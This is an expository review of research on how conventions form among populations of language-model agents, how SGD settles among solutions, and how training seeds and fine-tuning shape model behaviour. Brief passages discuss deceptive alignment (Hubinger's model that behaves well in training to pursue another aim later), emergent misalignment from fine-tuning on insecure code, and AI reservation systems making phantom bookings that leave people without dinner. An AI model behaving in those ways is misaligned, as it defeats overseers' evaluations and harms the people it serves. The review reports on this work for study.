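*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) gives a formula for how much chance affects which word wins. The formula comes from a model without rewards, in which each agent has a belief that assigns a probability to each word. In every interaction, a speaker draws a word from its belief, and the listener moves its belief a fraction α of the way towards that word.

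Suppose there are two words, "cat" and "dog", every agent's belief is 50–50, and α is 0.2. A speaker has to choose one word. If it could pass on its whole belief instead, nothing would ever change. When it chooses "cat", the listener's probability for "cat" rises to 0.6, so the listener is more likely to say "cat" when it speaks. The speaker was equally likely to choose "dog", so neither word has an advantage on average, but the population drifts until one of them takes over. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with the random spread of neutral genes.

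If each message contains m independently drawn words, a population of N agents needs on the order of mN²/α² interactions to reach agreement. Doubling the population therefore quadruples the total number of interactions and doubles the number per agent. Populations of 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 roughly followed this rule.

Now suppose speakers are slightly biased, so that the odds of choosing "cat" are always e^h times what their belief implies. The chance that "cat" wins from an even start is then approximately

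1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

Chance dominates when the number of agents, N, is well below α/(mh), and the bias dominates when N is well above it. Tanaka calls these regimes drift and selection. With h at 0.01, a speaker with an even belief chooses "cat" 50.25 per cent of the time. If α is 0.2 and each message is one word, the crossover is at about 20 agents. The chance that "cat" wins is 60 per cent with 8 agents, 77 per cent with 24 and 99.3 per cent with 100. The result is more random when agents respond more strongly to each message, and less random when messages are longer.

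Tanaka tried these two words with GPT-4o. With 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, and with 800 it was consistently "cat".

Flint and colleagues found the same shift from chance to certainty, but their agents differ from Tanaka's in two ways. First, some populations settle on the word that single agents favour less, which a fixed bias like Tanaka's can't explain because it always favours the same word. Second, in most of their simulations, at least one word tends to gain further ground once a population is close to agreeing on it. In Tanaka's model without a bias, a word that gets ahead is as likely to lose ground as to gain more. This difference may explain why Flint Ashery's populations of 200 needed no more interactions per agent than those of 24, when pure drift would have taken about eight times as many.

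### Who meets whom

In all these experiments, any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues took the simulated agents from Flint and colleagues' study and gave them fixed neighbours, in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other and slowest when each agent had four random neighbours. With four neighbours, QwQ populations choosing between "he" and "she" took 12 times as long to agree as fully connected ones. With 16 neighbours, QwQ populations took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair of options.

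Ellison found that local interaction speeds up the replacement of an existing convention. Passaro and colleagues measured how long a population takes to form a convention when it starts with none, and small groups that have already agreed on different words slow this process.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under all conditions. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. In fully connected populations of 100,000, "she" won every run, but when each agent had four neighbours, "he" won every run. Which of "tall" and "short" won also depended on the network. Both reversals became more consistent in larger populations, so they weren't due to chance.

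Fixed neighbours can also make agreement possible. Fully connected Llama populations of 1,000 or more agents never agreed on "old" or "young", but populations of the same size always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, the populations again failed to agree. Populations choosing between "less" and "more" agreed in only 10 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and four neighbours each, and larger populations never agreed, even after 100,000 rounds.

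The researchers also measured the share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn a convention among 10,000 agents. Here the "usual winner" is the word that wins from an empty start when everyone can meet everyone. The figures are medians over the word pairs, in per cent, and leave out conventions that collapsed by themselves:

| Model | Usual winner, everyone meets | Usual winner, four neighbours | Other word, everyone meets | Other word, four neighbours |
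|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Phi-4 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 26.2 | 10.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5 | 42.2 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7 | 30.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Conventions are usually easier to overturn when agents have few neighbours, though Llama is an exception. The position of the committed agents matters even more. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions.

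### How this compares with the selection theorems

These populations resemble those in Young's adaptive play, since agents respond to short records of past encounters that differ from agent to agent. If mistakes were equally likely, the theorems would predict a tie between two words with the same payoff. Language models break the tie because they respond differently to different words. The agents that treated M and Q differently after mirror-image histories violate Blume's condition that the names of the actions don't matter.

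Language model agents also make some mistakes much more often than others. We can count it as a mistake when an agent whose memory contains only one word chooses a different one. In some Llama populations, these mistakes are common enough to end one convention without outside help, while the opposite convention lasts. Bergin and Lipman showed that if mistake rates can depend on the state in this way, almost any long-run outcome is possible. For language models, we can read the rates from the probability tables instead of guessing them.

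Flint and colleagues stopped each run once the agents agreed, so their results also don't show how a population would divide its time among conventions in the long run. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so even a unanimous population should eventually leave its convention. Agreement on "short" among Llama agents, for example, is stable according to the equations for an infinitely large population. But in Passaro and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 agents, it collapsed without any committed agents, presumably because its basin is so small that the agents' own randomness carried them out of it.

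The shares in the table are only a rough guide to how many mistakes it would take to move a population from one convention to the other, because a committed agent repeats its deviation forever, whereas a mistake may happen only once. When everyone could meet everyone, the usual winner took more committed agents to overturn than the other word did in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. Four were ties, and in the other six the usual winner took fewer. In those six, rare mistakes might favour the other word over a long enough time, even though populations with no history settle on the usual winner.

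### Deployment as a push into another equilibrium

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that introducing capable AI systems into a society can move it to a worse equilibrium. They imagine three competing reservation systems that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Each system does its job well, but all the parties have adapted to one another in ways that leave them all worse off.

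The argument is that a new system can either alter the payoffs, so that the old arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, or push people across the boundary between two basins while the payoffs stay the same. In the second case, small details such as the timing or scale of a deployment may determine where the society ends up, and habits and infrastructure can make it hard to return. Trivedi and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is.

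The experiments with committed minorities show that a few well-placed agents can be enough to cause the second kind of change among language models. They can't show whether a population can end up with a worse convention this way, because every name in the naming game has the same payoff. A better test would be a stag hunt in which experimenters let a population of language models settle on stag, add a few agents that always hunt hare, and then remove them to see whether the population returns to stag.

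## Theory of gradient descent: which solutions training settles in

A neural network trains as a single program, but its training resembles the selection models in two ways: something pulls it towards nearby resting points, and noise can carry it away from them. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. The gradient of the loss tells us how fast the loss rises with each weight, so a small step against the gradient reduces the loss. Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates it from a small random batch of examples. If x is the list of weights and f(x) is the loss, each step is

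new x = x − η × (gradient of f at x + noise),

where η is the step size and the noise is the batch's sampling error.

A smaller step size η makes the noise weaker relative to the pull. Suppose the pull on a weight is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 steps with η at 0.01, the pull moves the weight by 1 and the noise moves it by about 0.1. Over 10,000 steps with η at 0.0001, the pull again moves it by 1, but the noise moves it by about 0.01, because more of the random pushes cancel. A small η therefore has much the same effect as a small mistake rate.

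Kandori, Mailath and Rob compared their model with simulated annealing, an optimisation method in which a program tries random changes to a solution. The program keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that makes the solution worse by d with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T falls during the run. Early on, the program can escape from poor solutions, and later it stays near a good one. In the KMR model, by contrast, the mistake rate stays fixed during a run. The population also has no overall objective to minimise, which is why it can end up hunting hare.

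### The cost of moving against the gradient

In *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) worked out how SGD with a constant step size divides its time among solutions. Like Young, they used Freidlin and Wentzell's theory, but they measured the noise a path needs instead of counting mistakes.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, and let one unit of time be 1/η steps. Without noise, the weights would move with velocity −∇f, where ∇f is the gradient. A path with velocity v costs

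|v + ∇f|² / (2σ²)

per unit of time, and the chance that SGD stays close to the path is about exp(−total cost/η). Moving downhill along the gradient costs nothing. The cheapest way up is to retrace such a path in reverse, with v = ∇f. This costs 2|∇f|²/σ² per unit of time, while the loss rises by |∇f|². Climbing by a height h therefore costs 2h/σ², whatever the shape of the slope.

The rest of the calculation uses the tree method. A solution's energy E is the lowest total cost of any tree pointing to it. The share of time that training spends at that solution in the long run is, to leading order, proportional to exp(−E/η). This is the formula from the selection theorems with exp(−1/η) in place of the mistake rate.

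Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10, solution B has a loss of 0.15, and the lowest pass between them has a loss of 0.25, with σ² = 1 and η = 0.01. The barrier to leaving A is 2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.30, and the barrier to leaving B is 2 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.20. The only tree pointing to A is the arrow from B to A, so A's energy is 0.20. By the same reasoning, B's is 0.30. Training therefore spends about exp(−0.10/0.01) = e⁻¹⁰, or roughly 1/22,000, as much time at B as at A. A higher pass would raise both barriers by the same amount and leave this ratio unchanged.

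With more solutions, the resistance to moving from one to another still differs from the resistance to returning by 2/σ² times the difference in loss. The energies are then E = 2f/σ², up to a shared constant, and training spends nearly all its time at the solution with the lowest loss. The logit rule gives the same kind of formula in a potential game, with the potential in place of the negative of the loss.

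The leading-order result leaves out the width of the basins, which can matter a lot in a large network. In the continuous-time approximation to SGD, the time spent in a bowl-shaped basin is also proportional to the basin's width in each direction. If B is twice as wide as A in 15 directions, the time spent in B relative to A grows by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, which outweighs the advantage of 22,000 that A gets from its lower loss. With η at 0.005, that advantage would be e²⁰, or about 490 million, and SGD would again spend more time in A. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar, 2026) uses classical results of this kind to help explain why SGD tends to find flat minima.

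The general theorem doesn't need Gaussian noise, but it does need several other assumptions:

- The loss is smooth and grows without limit as the weights grow. The points where its gradient is zero form a finite number of connected sets.
- The noise averages zero, has no fat tails, and has some randomness in every direction at every point.
- Far from the solutions, the pull is strong compared with the noise.
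- Noise can carry the weights from any solution to any other.

Smooth networks with normalisation layers and a penalty on large weights meet most of these conditions, but noise in every direction is a harder condition to meet. A batch's error is a combination of the errors of single examples, so a network with more weights than training examples has directions in which the noise never pushes it.

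### Why the lowest loss need not win

E equals 2f/σ² only if the noise is equally strong everywhere. Suppose its variance is 2 in A's basin and 1 in B's. The effective barrier to leaving A is now 0.15, while the one to leaving B is still 0.20, so SGD spends about 150 times as long at B, although B has the higher loss. Bergin and Lipman made the same point about mistake rates that differ between conventions.

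There is evidence that the noise does vary in this way. Azizian and colleagues cite experiments by Mori and others in which the variance of the noise in deep networks grew in proportion to the loss. In the model they draw from this work, the noise is also stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. In one dimension, suppose the variance equals the loss times the curvature at the bottom of the basin. Climbing from a loss of f₀ to a loss of f₁ then costs

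(2 / curvature) × log(f₁/f₀).

If both curvatures are 1, the barrier to leaving is 1.83 for A and 1.02 for B, so training still settles in A. If A's curvature is 2, its barrier falls to 0.92, and training settles in B. Azizian and colleagues prove a bound for many dimensions in which flatness also matters more than depth, because depth enters only through a logarithm.

The logarithm grows without limit as f₀ approaches zero. If a network fits every example perfectly, every batch has a gradient of zero, so no noise moves the weights. This violates the assumption of noise at every point. Wojtowytsch proved that SGD can then get trapped near a perfect solution and converge. If there are several perfect solutions far apart, a run stays with the first one that traps it, just as a population that makes no mistakes keeps its first convention. Which solution that is depends on the starting point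 and the random draw of the early batches.

### How long it takes to reach the lowest loss

In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025), Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues proved that SGD takes about exp(E/η) steps on average to reach the lowest loss. E measures the hardest obstacle a run may meet from its starting point, including obstacles off the direct route.

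Azizian and colleagues give an example of a loss function with three minima in a row, where runs start near the middle one. The best minimum is on one side, and on the other is a trap, a minimum deeper than the middle one. Some runs go straight to the best minimum. Others fall into the trap first and take so much longer to climb out that they determine the average time. Azizian and colleagues ran SGD 500 times at each of several step sizes η. The logarithm of the time rose linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope, and the times fell into two groups that roughly matched the two routes.

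In the example with A and B and noise of variance 1, a run that starts at B takes about e²⁰ steps, or 490 million, to leave. Halving the step size raises this to e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. A run of a million steps with a step size η of 0.01 is likely to cross a pass only if the climb is below about 0.07.

The exponent is zero if every local minimum has the lowest possible loss, and the time then grows more slowly than exponentially. Theorists have proved that some networks have no worse local minima if one hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. Narrower networks have worse local minima, but these can be made as shallow as we like if the number of units in the hidden layers is about the square root of the number of examples. For a trillion examples, the first result would require about a trillion units and the second about a million.

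### Does real training get near the long run?

The constant-step theorem is less relevant to real training runs because they stop after a limited time and engineers usually lower the step size towards the end. If the step size falls to zero at a suitable rate, SGD is certain to converge, but where it converges depends on the starting point and on early random steps. Azizian and colleagues knew of no result in 2024 that gave the long-run odds in this case. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) shows that if the step size is small enough and the run is not exponentially long, SGD almost certainly ends in the local minimum whose basin it started in.

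But lowering the step size slowly can also help SGD find the best solution. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, proved this for losses that are sums of many separate parts, each depending on only a few weights. One of their test functions adds up

(x² − 1)² + 0.3x

over all the weights. Each weight has a good minimum near −1 and a bad one near +1, and leaving the bad one requires a climb of about 0.72. With noise of variance 1 and η at 0.15, a weight leaves the bad minimum after about 14,000 steps and then spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time near the good one. With η at 0.015, leaving would take more than 10⁴¹ steps.

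Each weight's jitter adds to the total loss, so a constant step size must be inversely proportional to the number of weights for training to end close to the minimum total loss. The time to escape bad minima then grows exponentially with the number of weights. If the step size instead starts high and falls slowly, nearly all the weights reach their good minima before the jitter fades, and the number of steps grows only as a power of the number of weights. In an experiment with 400 weights that all started near the bad minimum, the median run took about 8 million steps, or 42 seconds.

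The weights of a neural network interact, so its loss doesn't split into small separate parts like this. The runs also succeeded on one function whose neighbouring weights interact, but the proof doesn't cover that function. No schedule is thought to work quickly for every loss function, because finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function is NP-hard.

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence from a language model. It compares the model's loss landscape to a steep valley with a river along the bottom. In a direction with curvature a, the influence of the weights' starting values fades after on the order of 1/(aη) steps, where η is the learning rate. The weights settle quickly across the valley, where curvature is high, but keep drifting along the river, where it is low.

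Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, for 10,000 steps and lowered the step size over the last 1,000. If the weights are in equilibrium across the valley, the loss from their jitter should be proportional to the step size. The final loss did change linearly with the final step size, except at the lowest values. Below about 0.00005, the loss rose again because the step size had fallen too fast for the weights to keep up. From the slope of the linear part, they estimated that about 5 million directions, or 4 per cent of the total, were steep.

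So the model came close to equilibrium within its valley, but only in a small share of directions. The theorem describes a much longer run, in which SGD has had time to leave each solution and return many times. The starting point and early steps are probably a better guide to which of several distant solutions an ordinary run finds.

Large models also rarely use plain SGD. Liu and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and is closely related to a method that uses only the gradient's sign. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) shows that SGD and the sign method can need opposite step-size schedules. If the noise fades near the optimum, SGD's updates shrink even at a constant step size, so keeping it constant can be best. The sign method's updates stay the same length unless the step size changes, so the step size has to fall.

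### One optimiser instead of many players

The selection theorems might apply to the parts of a trained network because the mathematics is nearly the same. But each player in those theorems responds to its own payoffs, whereas ordinary training changes all the parts together to improve one objective.

The stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0 shows how much this matters. Hunters who learn separately move towards stag only above 75 per cent. Now let one optimiser adjust both hunters' probabilities of choosing stag, p and q, to raise the total payoff, which is

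6 − 3p − 3q + 8pq.

The single optimiser raises p whenever q is above 37.5 per cent. If p and q both start at 50 per cent, the separate learners end up hunting hare and the single optimiser ends up hunting stag.

A single optimiser that maximises the players' total payoff faces no dilemma in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection gives a total of 2. If one player switches to cooperation, the total rises to 4, and if the other follows, it rises to 6. The first to switch still loses 1, but only the total counts. The players also don't need threats to control each other's behaviour, so nothing sustains the folk theorem equilibria that depend on punishment.

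A single optimiser can still get stuck, even though the two stag hunters' interests no longer conflict, because their choices still have to match. If both start with a 30 per cent chance of hunting stag, the optimiser moves them to hare, for a total payoff of 6, although they would get 8 if both hunted stag. Any small change from there reduces the total, whether it affects one hunter or both.

Several arrangements can also be equally good. Suppose one part of a network detects danger and another selects the response. The first part could signal danger with a high value or a low one, and the network would work equally well as long as the second part responded to that signal correctly. The choice is a convention, like which side of the road people drive on. With noise of constant strength, both versions have the same energy. Their behavior would look the same from outside unless someone combined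 the first part of one network with the second part of the other.

Differences in behaviour that training never tests are more worrying. Suppose a network learns to imitate two players from records in which both always cooperate. It could respond to a defection like grim trigger or like win-stay lose-shift and have the same training loss, because no record contains a defection. After the first accidental defection, the grim trigger version would defect forever, while the win-stay lose-shift version would soon return to cooperation.

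We can't tell from Azizian and colleagues' theorem which version to expect. It treats a connected set of points with zero gradient as one solution, so if a path of equally good weights joins the two versions, it gives only the total share of time training spends on them. A penalty on large weights, the network's design or the order of the data may favour one version. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such influences inductive biases. The open problems it lists include which conditions lead training to each kind of solution, and whether batch noise is essential for exploration or merely convenient.

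These arguments are about how training changes the weights. If the parts of a trained network had different aims, they might still adapt to one another while the network runs, as language-model agents do when they read a record of past rounds. The selection theorems could then apply more directly, with the parts as players.

### How training might produce parts with their own aims

Kidd's *Selection processes for subagents* asks why training for a single objective would produce such parts in the first place. It suggests five possible reasons:

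- **Speed.** An animal that meets a predator may not know at first whether to fight or flee. It could plan for both at once and choose when it sees how strong the predator is.
- **Simplicity.** Several small circuits, each serving one goal, may be easier for training to find than one large circuit that serves them all.
- **Prediction.** A network that has to predict groups of people may learn to simulate them, and those simulations could start to influence its own decisions.
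- **Changing demands.** If the need to find food and the need to avoid predators vary separately, separate systems may be easier to learn and less likely to fail together.
- **Criticism.** A system may perform better if one part looks for flaws in another's work.

The argument from simplicity fits best with the theory of SGD. A small circuit fixes fewer weights and leaves the others free, so networks that contain it take up more of the space of possible weights. Kidd suspects that four small circuits could together take up much more of this space than one large circuit that does the same work. In the long run, SGD spends more time in wider basins, other things being equal. But a short training run may still miss a solution that takes up a large volume, and many small circuits do their work without having any aims.

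Kidd proposes testing the argument from speed by giving a network a crucial piece of information only just before its last layer, then checking whether it had prepared separate plans in the earlier layers. For the argument from simplicity, a commenter suggests the task of estimating the median of two sets of numbers combined. If the sets are far apart, the network can handle each one separately and take the midpoint between the largest number in the lower set and the smallest in the upper one. The closer the sets are, the more it has to compare numbers across them.

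Kidd describes the post as rough thoughts and reports no experiments. Kidd isn't certain that even human brains contain subagents, and leaves open whether a network would form specialised parts only if it were trained on its tasks one after another. If so, the order of the tasks could determine which parts the network has.

### Parts with their own rewards

Some AI systems have parts that train on different rewards, which brings back the conflicts that a single optimiser removes. In a debate, for example, two models argue before a judge, and each earns a reward for winning.

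Training may also never settle. Suppose one part adjusts x to lower the product xy, while the other adjusts y to raise it. Neither moves at x = y = 0, but from any other point they circle around it. Each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + η²), so with η at 0.1 the distance doubles about every 139 steps. No single loss is reduced by both parts, so we can't read the energies from one. The tree method can still work if we calculate the transition costs from each part's own pull and noise.

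A single model can have a similar problem if it learns from data it generates, because changing the weights also changes the data. Athreya and colleagues point out that the usual gradient ignores this change in the data, so the average step may not reduce any fixed loss. In reinforcement learning, too, a model's experience changes as its behaviour improves, and UK AISI lists the resting points of this process as another open problem.

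The safety case for debate depends on these questions. Some proposals come with a proof that honest answers are the best strategy in equilibrium, but the proof protects users only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium. UK AISI asks whether learning theory could be used to detect when training is stuck in a local minimum, and whether some step size would guarantee that debate training converges to such an equilibrium.

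## Training runs: do repeated trainings end in the same behaviour?

Researchers can repeat a training run with the same data and settings and change only the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. If the finished networks behave alike, we can predict how a new one will behave from its data and settings, but if they don't, we also need to know what happened during its run.

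Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described two possibilities in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Under high path dependence, training runs can end in very different models, because what a network learns next depends on what it has already learned. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data, whatever happened early on. The difference matters most for behaviour that training doesn't test. Hubinger's main concern was a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other aim later. During training, it behaves exactly like a model that has the intended aim.

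If path dependence is high, a lab that copies another lab's recipe may get a different system, so tests of one system are a poor guide to the other. But features that appear early will probably last, so checks halfway through training are useful. If path dependence is low, tests of one system are a good guide to the other, but a check halfway through training can mislead because later training may replace the features present at that point.

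The evidence in 2022 was mixed. Hubinger cited copies of BERT, an early language model, that were given the same further training but sometimes generalised in completely different ways. However, some networks that learned arithmetic made errors for a very long time and then arrived at the exact algorithm, an effect called grokking. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as we would get it by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, meaning that repeated trainings end in similar behaviour, but thought the truth could lie in between.

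### Equal scores, different answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the seed matters in language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It uses ten training runs for each size, including some that already existed. All fifty runs used the same collection of text and took 143,000 steps.

The seed made little difference to the scores. On four tasks where the models did better than chance, only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were runs of the largest model, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked.

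Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs with Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between runs, measured by κ, rose to about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by 10,000 steps and stayed there. If a question has four options and chance agreement is 25 per cent, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer about 63 per cent of the time, and this can be true even if they have the same score. Perhaps the runs agreed more at first because language models early in training rely mostly on how common each word is, which is the same in every run.

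The networks could disagree like this even if they solve the task in the same way. Small models often give several options nearly equal probability, so a tiny difference can change which one ranks highest. Van der Wal and colleagues found that they could extract similar amounts of grammatical information from the networks' internal representations across seeds.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, checked when each of the same fifty runs acquired a particular ability. One test was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. The ability appeared suddenly and at different times in different runs. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million had it by the end.

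The jump came when some attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a network draws on, developed patterns that suited the task. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the network from just before it, and this recovered most of the ability. The larger networks all learned to continue the sequence, though at different times.

### Abilities that only some runs learn

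Ten runs are too few to show how outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, with networks in one able to add the longer numbers and those in the other mostly unable to. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks got larger. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could have seen a sudden jump instead, at whichever size a run first happened to succeed.

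Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further. The training data mixed news text with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses scores 25 per cent on these questions, and a model that doesn't answer in the required format scores close to zero. Each row of the table describes 80 runs:

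| Weights in the model | Share of multiple-choice data | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near zero |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near zero, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or above |

Either more relevant data or a larger model made the runs behave alike. The split was not visible in the overall training loss, whose values formed a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

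Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of equilibrium selection, because two different solutions fit the training data. Networks learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" They could do this by moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that can sing does move", but the training data contained no questions made from such sentences. Other sentences in the data indirectly favoured one rule or the other.

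When 90 per cent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent on the sentences that separate the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some learned the wrong rule and scored zero. In some runs, networks learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences favoured the correct one.

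Here the larger networks were more consistent within a run, but the runs were no longer alike. Size seems to make a network more reliable at what training rewards, but it doesn't determine how the network will behave when training allows two answers. Likewise, if a network learns to cooperate from records without any defections, its response to the first defection might depend on the seed. As with Crawford's groups of people, the best available prediction is a probability for each outcome. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the starting weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation, so both the starting point and accidents during training seem to matter.

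### Side effects of fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a trained language model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. The results varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bars imply, since those bars cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. When two training recipes are each run once, a small difference in their results may therefore be due to chance.

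*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) applied the same check to a side effect relevant to alignment. After fine-tuning to change the style of its answers, the model gave stereotyped answers more often in all three runs, by 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 percentage points. Only the largest increase was clearly different from zero, and all three runs would show an increase one time in eight if increases and decreases were equally likely. The side effect may well be real, but its size varied too much between runs for a single run to estimate it reliably.

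Emergent misalignment is a much more dramatic side effect. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. A model could fit the insecure code examples by misbehaving only when it writes code or by misbehaving in general. Experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected the model to misbehave in general.

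The general form appears in many models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. A single rank-1 adapter, an add-on that can change one weight matrix in only one direction, was enough. Soligo, Turner and colleagues report in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that the internal representations of this misbehaviour converge too.

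*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried to change the outcome by varying the training path. It tested 29 step-size schedules on one model and one set of bad examples, and found no run that fitted the examples as well as the others but stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is evidence for low path dependence, although a step-size schedule is only one way to alter the path.

Mixing harmless examples into the training data might keep the misbehaviour narrow, but researchers disagree about whether it works. According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), much of the disagreement comes from how models are tested, because longer test prompts substantially change how misaligned the same model appears. Two models can therefore seem to have settled on different behaviour when only the test prompts differ.

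### Rival mechanisms in one network

A network can also switch from one way of solving a task to another during a single run. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a network with two layers to label handwritten characters. In each example, the network saw two characters with their labels and then a third character, which was of the same kind as one of the first two. It had to give the third character's label. Since each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, two mechanisms could solve the task:

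- **Copying.** The network finds the matching character in the example and copies its label. This is a form of in-context learning.
- **Remembering.** The network has stored the usual label of each character in its weights, and picks that label from the two in the example.

In training, the network can get the right answer either by copying the label from the example or by remembering it. To tell these mechanisms apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the example, so that copying would produce the swapped label and remembering would produce the usual one. The network copied at first. Both mechanisms were present between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, and after that remembering took over.

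Only the first layer changed much during the switch. When the researchers put the fully trained second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost exactly as before. The mechanisms therefore used the same second layer while competing for the first.

This sharing helps explain why copying appeared at all. Singh and colleagues also trained a network on examples whose labels kept changing, so that only copying could work. The network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when it was given the second layer from the network that had learned to remember.

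They then reversed the order, starting with examples that only remembering could solve and switching to the ordinary ones later. If they switched early, copying appeared for a while and then faded. If they waited until remembering had fully developed, copying never appeared. The network ended up remembering in both cases, so the early training did not change the final mechanism.

Singh and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall with a simple loss function. In outline, it is

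(error of copying + μ) × (error of remembering) + α × (overlap between the two).

Copying is quicker to learn than remembering, but it has a disadvantage, μ, that training can never remove. If μ is above zero, the loss reaches zero only when remembering is perfect and copying is gone, so copying appears first and then fades. If μ is zero, either mechanism alone can bring the loss to zero, and copying stays because it is learned faster.

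Copying seemed to be at a disadvantage in the real network because the matching character in the example was usually a different drawing from the one the network had to label, which made it harder to match. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing, copying appeared and remained. It also showed no sign of fading in a network with twelve layers. So in the long run the network used the more accurate mechanism, or the faster one if neither was more accurate.

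"Coopetition" is a game theory term for rivals that also cooperate, but these mechanisms are not players with their own payoffs. Training changes both mechanisms to reduce one shared loss, much as the single optimiser adjusted both stag hunters.

### Simple solutions first, accurate ones later

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, offer a more general explanation of such switches. They trained networks with 2.65 million weights on sequences of input-output pairs. Each sequence followed a hidden rule from a fixed set of M rules, and the network had to predict the next output from the earlier pairs.

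A network can solve this task in a general way by estimating the rule from the pairs alone, which also works for rules it has never seen. Or it can specialise by memorising the M rules and working out which one is in use. Specialising is always more accurate on the training data, but as M grows, the advantage shrinks and there is more to memorise.

With only a few rules, the networks went straight to the specialised solution. With 16 to 128 rules, they first came close to the general solution, then left it for the specialised one. With 362 or more, they reached the general solution and stayed there.

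Carroll and colleagues explain this with internal model selection, a principle from Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and moves it towards those that fit the data. How much belief a solution attracts depends on its loss and also on how many nearby weights work almost as well, which favours simple solutions. A solution's complexity is roughly the number of weights it really uses. With n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of an accurate, complex solution over a simple, less accurate one is approximately

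n × (extra loss of the simple one) − (extra complexity of the accurate one) × log n.

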